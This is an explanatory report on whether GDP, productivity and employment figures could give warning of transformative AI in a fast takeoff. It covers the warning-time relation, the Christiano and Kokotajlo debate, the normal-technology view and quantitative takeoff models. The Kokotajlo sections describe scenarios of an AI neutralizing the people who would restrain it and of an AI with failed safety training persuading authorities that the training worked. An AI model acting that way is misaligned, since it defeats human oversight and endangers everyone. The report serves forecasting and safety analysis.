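# Whether economic statistics can warn of transformative AI in a fast takeoff

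## What it means for an economic statistic to give warning

Economic statistics are figures that government agencies publish, usually every month or quarter, on how much an economy produces, how many people it employs and how much workers produce per hour. Central banks use them to set interest rates, and legislatures use them to write budgets. Since about 2020, economists and AI researchers have argued over whether these figures could give warning of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

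On one view, AI spreads through the economy as it improves, so growth and employment shift years before AI reaches its full power, and forecasters should base their AI forecasts mainly on growth and employment figures. On the other view, these figures change only after the most important development has happened, so a government that waited for them would learn of it too late.

### Output, productivity and employment

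Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. The *Glossary* of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles GDP, defines it as the value of what industry and government produce, minus the value of what they use up in producing it, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. The headline figure is normally the percentage change in "real" GDP, which is GDP with inflation taken out. Employment is the number of people who have jobs.

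Labor productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity compares output with all inputs together, including machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with trench digging. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Alice and Bob have the same total factor productivity. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because he schedules the work better, so his total factor productivity is higher than theirs. The US labor productivity figure that the press cites most covers businesses outside farming, which accounted for about 76% of GDP in 2023. It has grown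 by roughly 2.1% a year since 1947.

The bureau's handbook page, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, connects the two measures:

growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labor's share of costs × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

If companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips and output rises only as much as expected from the added equipment, labor productivity rises but total factor productivity does not. A rise in either measure is also not enough to identify its cause, because better management can raise both, just as better software can.

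An indicator leads an event if it moves beforehand and lags the event if it moves afterwards. A wet street is a lagging indicator of rain, but for someone with a leaky cellar it is also a leading indicator of a flood. Whether an economic series leads or lags likewise depends on which event one cares about. The Conference Board, a business research group, took over the official US indexes in 1995, and its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts series by when they turn relative to booms and recessions. Average weekly hours and new orders turn early, the average length of time people stay unemployed turns late, and employment and production are "coincident", meaning they move with the cycle, because they more or less define it.

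Economists could do this sorting because they had half a century of recessions to check each series against. There is no past case of transformative AI to check against, so calling a series a "leading indicator" of it has to rest on an argument about the order of events. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* follows twelve series for signs of an AI-driven break in growth. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators" because it reasoned that a real transformation should ultimately show up in the direct measures. The two views disagree about how soon that would happen. On July 1, 2026, the lab rated output growth, labor productivity growth and total factor productivity growth all as neutral evidence.

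### Transformative AI, takeoff and the decisive event

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Since the comparison leaves a lot to judgment, he added three more specific descriptions, any one of which would do:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive the transition.
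- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages (as of 2016).
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its center that drives the transition itself.

Only the job-replacing kind acts directly on the labor market. The other two could in principle change the world a great deal while most people still went to work as usual, at least for a time.

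Other definitions center on the economy. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone used it wherever it was profitable. Because this definition is conditional, the software counts as transformative before anyone has measured the growth. The Industrial Revolution is also a vague standard of comparison. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that nobody has made clear what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about a change of that order. Muehlhauser gives a rough sense of the size in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. He adds in a footnote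 that AI's impact might be more or less "locked in" well before it happens.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to overwhelming influence. Estimates of its length are hard to interpret unless they specify when it starts and ends. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy starts with AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends with AI that could do all of them. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts takeoff at human-level AI, about where Davidson's model ends, and ends it at superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mistakenly describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's definition.

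In this report, a fast takeoff is one in which AI capability jumps within months or a year or two, before earlier systems have changed the wider economy much. "Slow takeoff" has a narrower definition, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

People who think takeoff could be fast usually point to AI research automation, in which AI systems design, code, test and improve AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Automation can range from asking a model for hypotheses to having AI systems carry out all four stages. If the resulting systems are better at research than the ones that built them, each generation can speed up work on the next, and this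 can happen inside a handful of companies.

The decisive event is the development after which a warning is of little use. One version is the "point of no return", which Daniel Kokotajlo defines in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* as the day when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them by much. He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI agent still in confinement, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the problem seriously. Growth figures might well be moving already in the second case, but they could be flat in the other two. Kokotajlo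 also allows that control might slip away over several years, in which case anyone planning around the event has to choose a date for it.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventor into general use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first existing and its having a measurable effect on the wider economy. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, although a user count doesn't measure an effect on output. Sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the lag by helping with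 its own deployment.

### The warning-time relation

Put these on one clock, and start it when AI first has the capabilities that will later move the economy. After the diffusion lag, the economy begins to change. After a further detection delay, published data show the change clearly enough to tell it from noise. The decisive event comes at the end of takeoff. The time left between the clear data and the event is

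**warning time = length of takeoff − diffusion lag − detection delay**

Detection delay includes the time agencies need to collect, publish and correct the figures, and the time needed to see whether a change in growth lasts. Growth varies from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to AI, so one quarter of high growth is little evidence of an effect from AI.

Suppose takeoff lasts five years, the diffusion lag is two years and the detection delay is one. The economy starts to change at the end of year two, the data are clear at the end of year three, and the decisive event comes at the end of year five, which leaves two years of warning. If takeoff instead lasts two years and the other numbers stay the same, the warning time is two minus two minus one, or minus one year, so the statistics only confirm what has happened a year after the decisive event. The figures are still accurate in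 this case. They look ordinary on the day of the decisive event because the economy has been ordinary until then. Cutting the detection delay to zero would raise the warning time only to zero. Cutting the diffusion lag to six months, with the detection delay still at one year, would give six months of warning.

A warning that comes before the decisive event is still of little use if it leaves less than the response time, which is how long a government or company needs to act once warned. With two years of warning, a regulator that can put emergency rules in place in eighteen months has six months to spare, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency finishes a year after the event. We can't assume that institutions will speed up along with the technology. Chan and colleagues point out that working out a new technology's effects and how to respond to them already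 takes years, and that rushing may produce bans that are too broad or unenforceable.

The subtraction that gives the warning time is simple, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers. Takeoff has to be measured up to the decisive event. A model that runs until AI can do every cognitive task may run well past that point, and using its takeoff length would overstate the warning. The starting point can also be wrong. Kokotajlo observes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the capabilities that speed up growth may differ from those that bring on a point of no return, and that each set may have its own lag. If the capabilities that drive growth arrive late, or only after the event, the wait for them also has to be subtracted from the warning time.

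### Warning of what

A decision-maker may worry about several kinds of decisive event, which this section has so far treated as one. One is economic upheaval, with mass layoffs, falling wages and whole occupations disappearing. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. A third is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state.

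The diffusion lag works differently in the two cases. AI cannot put millions of people out of work until employers have adopted it, so a slow rollout delays the harm and the signal by about the same amount. Suppose layoffs build up over three years from their first measurable effect, and the data need one year to show them. Two years of the process are then still to come when the figures become clear, whether diffusion took two years beforehand or twenty. The statistic measures the harm people are worried about, but the warning may still come too late, since workers need time to retrain and layoffs could spread faster than they can do so.

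Loss of control could start with one AI system inside one company, before employers widely adopt AI, and a seizure of power could start with whoever commands that system. Chan and colleagues note that automating AI research could itself leave control over AI development in fewer hands. The diffusion lag delays the signal in economic statistics but need not delay these harms, so it can shorten the warning time by its full length. Sarma and colleagues conclude that labor and education policy can follow economic evidence, while safety and security measures should follow evidence of what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it.

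The same employment figure can therefore give fair warning of layoffs but come too late to warn of a loss of control. In the two-year takeoff above, the first measurable job losses happen at the same time as the loss of control, and the data show the job losses clearly a year later. Most of the layoffs would still not have happened by then, so a labor ministry could do something about them.

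## Whether faster growth or the decisive event comes first

Growth figures can warn of a decisive event only if AI speeds up the economy before the event happens. Paul Christiano thinks this order is more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that the decisive event will come years before growth picks up. Since 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued instead that slow adoption will hold back AI's dangers as well as its benefits.

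### Christiano's case for growth first

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that economic growth would speed up before the most powerful AI systems existed. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will probably build a slightly weaker AI system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Christiano thinks the weaker system would already be nearly as useful, so companies would put it to work. For example, AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year might come some years before AI that could make it grow by 100% a year.

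Weaker systems must come first in some sense, even if only by a few hours. The dispute is over how useful they would be. Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are quite similar to ours, but chimpanzees have no industry or science, so perhaps a small improvement in intelligence can make an enormous difference to what it achieves. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful.

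A useful system may have little effect on output if nobody is allowed to use it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist for some time without making everybody rich. Capability would rise step by step, as Christiano expects, but most of the increase would not show up in GDP.

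Christiano's definition of slow takeoff makes this view testable. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

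AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and there was probably another exception between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The slower doubling has come first ever since, even through the Industrial Revolution. This gives Christiano some support, but the older exception coincides with the beginning of farming, one of the few changes in history big enough to compare with transformative AI.

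The test also leaves out the decisive event. It is only about which of two growth rates comes first, so a world could pass it even if people lost control of AI before either doubling.

### What the test implies about early growth

AI can improve gradually and still show up in GDP very suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might barely affect total output until it is about to overtake the rest of the economy. In a reply from about 2023, Christiano worked through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work:

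**total output = human output + AI output**

Hold human output constant for the moment, and let AI output multiply by *g* every year. Total output doubles over the next year when

human output + *g* × AI output = 2 × (human output + AI output)

which gives AI output = human output ÷ (*g* − 2). If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. The total then goes from two units to four, since AI goes from one to three. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output.

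| Years before the one-year doubling begins | Tripling: AI output as a share of human output | Tripling: growth over the next year | Tenfold: AI output as a share of human output | Tenfold: growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/81 | 2.4% | 1/80,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1/27 | 7.1% | 1/8,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1/9 | 20% | 1/800 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 1/80 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1/8 | 100% |

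If AI output triples each year and human output stays constant, total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the four years before the one-year doubling, just short of the doubling the test requires. But human output grows too, and if it grows by 3% a year, the factor is about 2.2, which passes. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only about an eighth over those four years, or about a quarter with 3% human growth, which isn't close to passing. The dividing line is near threefold annual growth, as Christiano says.

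Suppose a forecaster would take notice once AI added two percentage points to annual growth. The first such year starts about 4.2 years before the one-year doubling begins in the tripling case, and about 1.75 years before in the tenfold case. The forecaster has to wait for that year to end, which leaves about 3.2 years of warning with tripling and nine months with tenfold growth, even if the agencies publish their figures instantly.

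Christiano thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to make takeoff slower than this model implies. People and AI systems produce more together than separately, so weaker AI adds more to output than the model implies, and growth starts earlier. AI that can only handle short tasks still needs people to complete long projects, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. He also noted that computers and other equipment can't multiply as fast as AI labor, and that investment in AI can't keep rising so quickly forever. Even so, he had raised his estimate of the chance that the world would fail his test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on worlds that would only just fail.

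Christiano also saw reasons for a faster takeoff. One is that few people work on AI research, but companies might assign half of their AI systems to it. AI progress could then accelerate once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. A few million workers out of a few billion produce roughly a thousandth of human output. If AI output tripled in a year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If automated research then raised AI's annual growth from threefold to tenfold, the one-year doubling would begin about two years later instead of more than six. So in Christiano's model, growth could be on course to give years of warning but end up giving very little because AI companies automated their research.

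He thought the biggest question was how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, takeoff would very likely pass his test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff passed would depend heavily on how investors valued AI.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In his 2020 reply, Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI capability, each with its own lag. Anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to show that the capabilities behind them are closely related and the lags are similar. He compares forecasting AI from GDP trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperature, because both use an effect to predict its cause.

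Suppose the capabilities that raise growth arrive in year one and take three years to affect output, while the dangerous capabilities arrive in year two and take one year to lead to a point of no return. The point of no return then comes in year three and faster growth in year four, even though the capabilities that raise growth arrived first. If the two lags were swapped, growth would pick up in year two and the point of no return would come in year five.

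Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come just as growth accelerates, or years later, and he calls his arguments inconclusive. He takes this as support for his main claim that GDP is only loosely connected to what matters. This is fair, but it shows only that GDP is an unreliable warning, not that it always comes too late. To show that the danger probably comes first, he needs reasons to think that the AI capabilities behind it arrive sooner than those that speed up growth, or that they take effect with less delay.

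He also describes a scenario that meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but in which economic growth gives no warning. A government and a leading technology company pool the country's big computing centers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralize the people who would restrain it, but too expensive to transform the economy. Output later doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, which meets the test, but the point of no return passed before any of this growth.

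In another of his scenarios, people have plenty of warning. Weaker AI systems earn huge profits, smaller failures frighten the public, and many competing projects make visible progress. But deployment around the world takes years, so the point of no return comes while growth is still normal. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, without a period of 30% growth in between. Christiano's description of a world already in upheaval would be accurate in this scenario, but growth figures would still be useless as a warning.

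### How the danger could outrun growth

Kokotajlo lists eight ways the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, plus a ninth catch-all for any he has missed. The simplest is a fast takeoff in which all the important skills are closely linked. AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and then to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth accelerates shortly after the point of no return. AI systems so far have been much better at some kinds of work than at others, which is evidence against such a tight link. But Kokotajlo replies that if the skills arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the profitable ones, so GDP is a poor guide in that case too.

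A political or military takeover might also be possible with AI that is too expensive to cause an economic boom. New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the people it replaces, while a single system advising a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Even if that system produced ten times as much value, it would add less than $4 billion a year, or less than 0.004% of a world economy of about $100 trillion. An early, expensive system could therefore have too small an effect on GDP to notice. The takeover would have to happen before prices fell, though, because cheaper systems would spread through the economy and show up in GDP.

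Kokotajlo thinks the decisive event could come before growth speeds up. Faster growth requires new products, tests, factories and robots, and established firms stand in the way. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and politics can move faster than war. An AI system whose safety training has failed may not need to conquer anything. It may only need to help persuade the authorities that the training worked, and many respected people will probably be telling them so already. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the more dramatic political takeovers look less likely, but officials who want to believe a system is safe may still be easy to persuade.

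Governments could also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, so growth would stay normal even though the technology to raise it existed. This is plausible for a state that pays for AI out of a military budget, but less so for a company that needs revenue from customers to pay for its computers, unless it expects to gain more by using its best systems for its own research.

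The last of these routes requires no secrecy. Kokotajlo imagines research tools improving so fast that developers build several better generations before the first one affects growth. If a new generation arrives every six months and each takes two years to affect output, the economy is always responding to systems four generations old. One of the newer generations might bring on the point of no return almost at once. This is probably his strongest case, because ordinary delays in adoption are enough to make faster growth arrive after the point of no return, without anyone planning a coup. It depends on research continuing to speed up without much help from the wider economy. If each generation needs new chip factories and power plants, for example, investment will raise output earlier.

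### European conquest and the 30% answer

Kokotajlo offers European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In his view, most non-Western societies had by then passed the point of no return and could do little to stop European domination. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth really picked up around 1850, so a statistician watching world output would have noticed the change about 150 years after 1700.

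The example shows that power can shift decisively without a boom in world output. It is weaker evidence about AI, because conquest relied on ships and navigation, while the later boom relied largely on steam engines, a different technology. With AI, the same general system might be good at both strategy and office work, so the shift in power and the boom could come much closer together. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

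One objection to Kokotajlo's view is that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could cause a point of no return, so at least some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that accelerating world output means automating an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%. He thinks that by then AI could easily have gained the few abilities needed for at least one point of no return.

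How early growth statistics could warn of transformative AI depends on how much acceleration a forecaster is waiting for. Suppose AI takes over 30% of working time at no cost and people move to the remaining 70% of tasks. Output could then rise by about 43%. To add two percentage points to one year's growth, AI would need to take over only about 2% of working time that year. A forecaster who could detect two extra points would therefore get a signal well before AI had automated 30% of tasks. But the signal depends on employers having handed the tasks over to AI. AI that could do 30% of tasks but is used for only 1% may already have dangerous abilities while growth looks normal.

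Another objection is that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague measure of the right thing, and he thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better proxy.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI's effects, good or bad, can come so far ahead of its adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that better AI methods affect the world only after developers turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations rebuild their work around them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank audience illustrate these stages with programming, where a language model comes first, followed by an AI code editor, then people making simple apps for themselves, and finally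 software adapted closely to each person.

Each step can take a long time. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In risky settings, mistakes slow adoption further. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

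They argue that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deploying AI, so faster progress in AI methods does not by itself bring a catastrophe closer. If this is right, a decisive event should usually come after widespread use, and the change would have years to show up in economic figures.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospital. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such figures in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, by pointing to an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but the uses counted included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked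 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys count different uses of AI, and neither measures output.

The more important point in the AI Futures Project's reply is that, in its scenario, only AI companies, governments and the military have to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their newest models in their own work. A decades-long lag in hospitals is therefore weak evidence about how quickly these companies will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about a seizure of power.

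Kapoor and Narayanan have also narrowed what their adoption argument covers. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay and agreed with them about jobs, noting that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that slow diffusion is their argument about the labor market. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. So even on their view, a major AI-assisted attack could come while growth and employment look ordinary.

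Slow diffusion is therefore reassuring only if it slows the dangers as well. Otherwise it shortens the warning time. The AI Futures Project's examples of rapid uptake are better news for someone who relies on GDP. So is the possibility that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, because companies could then deploy each system widely before a much better one replaced it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, makes the related point against Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual early effects do not show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies.

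The two camps disagree most about AI research automation. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual, year-on-year economic gains. They think better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation and the need to learn from real use. But in a footnote to their September newsletter, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

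Early evidence on this point was mixed. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, noted in 2026 that Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated events were moving about 65% as fast as they had forecast in their scenario *AI 2027*. But AI's speedup of its own development was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The second number matters more for the order of events, because automated research is what would let AI capability outpace the economy.

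## How long takeoff lasts in quantitative models

If automated research lets AI advance faster than the economy, the length of takeoff limits how much warning economic statistics can give. Several groups have estimated that length with mathematical models since 2023. Their estimates range from a few months to more than ten years, partly because they define the start and end of takeoff differently.

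### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably switch to AI within about a year. He estimated about a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25% for less than one year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten years.

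The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling software efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. As AI crosses this gap, it takes over more of the work of improving software and chips, so effective compute grows faster. If the gap were 10,000-fold, crossing it would take four years with effective compute growing tenfold a year, but only two if AI's help with research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year.

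With Davidson's original settings, this model gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do everything. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected.

Davidson also distinguished capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. His 20% and 100% figures both refer to AI's abilities, which show up in GDP only once they are put to use. Slow adoption could delay impact takeoff and also make it more abrupt. If companies kept their best systems for their own research for two years and then sold them all at once, the economic effects would arrive suddenly even though the abilities had improved gradually.

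### The research feedback equation

More recent models focus on software. A company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as it has one, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In a software intelligence explosion, automated research accelerates AI progress through better software alone, while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model it with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

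**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ gives the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

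While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)**

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research and never gets tired. So full automation is not enough for an explosion.

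The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β. This is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1.

### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues took λ and β from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from the history of three subfields of AI. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

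The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace from software improvements alone. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which gives

**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

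Most of the acceleration comes late. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the 17 months contain a little over three years of software progress, which is fast but conceivable. In the model, all later doublings together take less than two months, so software quality would become infinite before month 19. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

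The value of λ may also be too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes the economic model behind these equations, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase takes about 23 months. Two models with the same r can therefore give quite different durations.

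The uncertainty in r matters much more. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which progress fades. The interval for language models, the most relevant subfield, lies wholly above 1 but still allows very different takeoff speeds. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 11 months when r is 3.21, but takes more than seven years to do so when r is 1.07.

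The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill used data from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. In that case, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. They also measure research labor by counting the people who published papers in a field, and defining the field too narrowly or too broadly can bias the result in either direction.

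### Years of progress in one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden consider a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. They ask how many years of ordinary AI progress would fit into the year after the replacement if computing power stayed constant.

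"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The faster progress would begin with systems that already match top experts in AI research.

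Davidson and Houlden's results depend on three inputs. The first is how much software research speeds up immediately when AI takes over, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. They put those limits 6 to 16 factors of ten above current efficiency, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. As software approaches the limits, r falls and progress slows.

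Most of the headline result comes from the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. Even without further acceleration, an eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in one year, or four years of overall progress. So an r slightly below 1 would not necessarily rule out several years of progress in one year. But the evidence for the speed-up is thin. One of the sources is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

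### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project estimates the time from an "automated coder", which can do all the coding at a leading AI company, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

For *AI 2027*, the group used a simpler method, which forecaster Eli Lifland describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly recalls, people would need about three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, but the coder would make research five times as fast, so the step would take about three fifths of a year. Lifland thinks the biggest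 weakness was the estimate of how long people would need without AI, because it's hard even to know how to ask about it.

The newer model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding speeds up research only to a point, because a company that could write any program instantly would still have a limited number of chips to test its ideas on. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model. Better taste can keep helping for longer because it makes each experiment more valuable. Whether it is enough to drive an explosion depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

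With the group's median settings in December 2025, each successive doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The full model also includes growth in computing power and better coding, so AI can still reach superintelligence when improvements in taste alone would not be enough.

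With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. His estimates imply a 30% chance that takeoff lasts one to three years and a 40% chance that it lasts longer.

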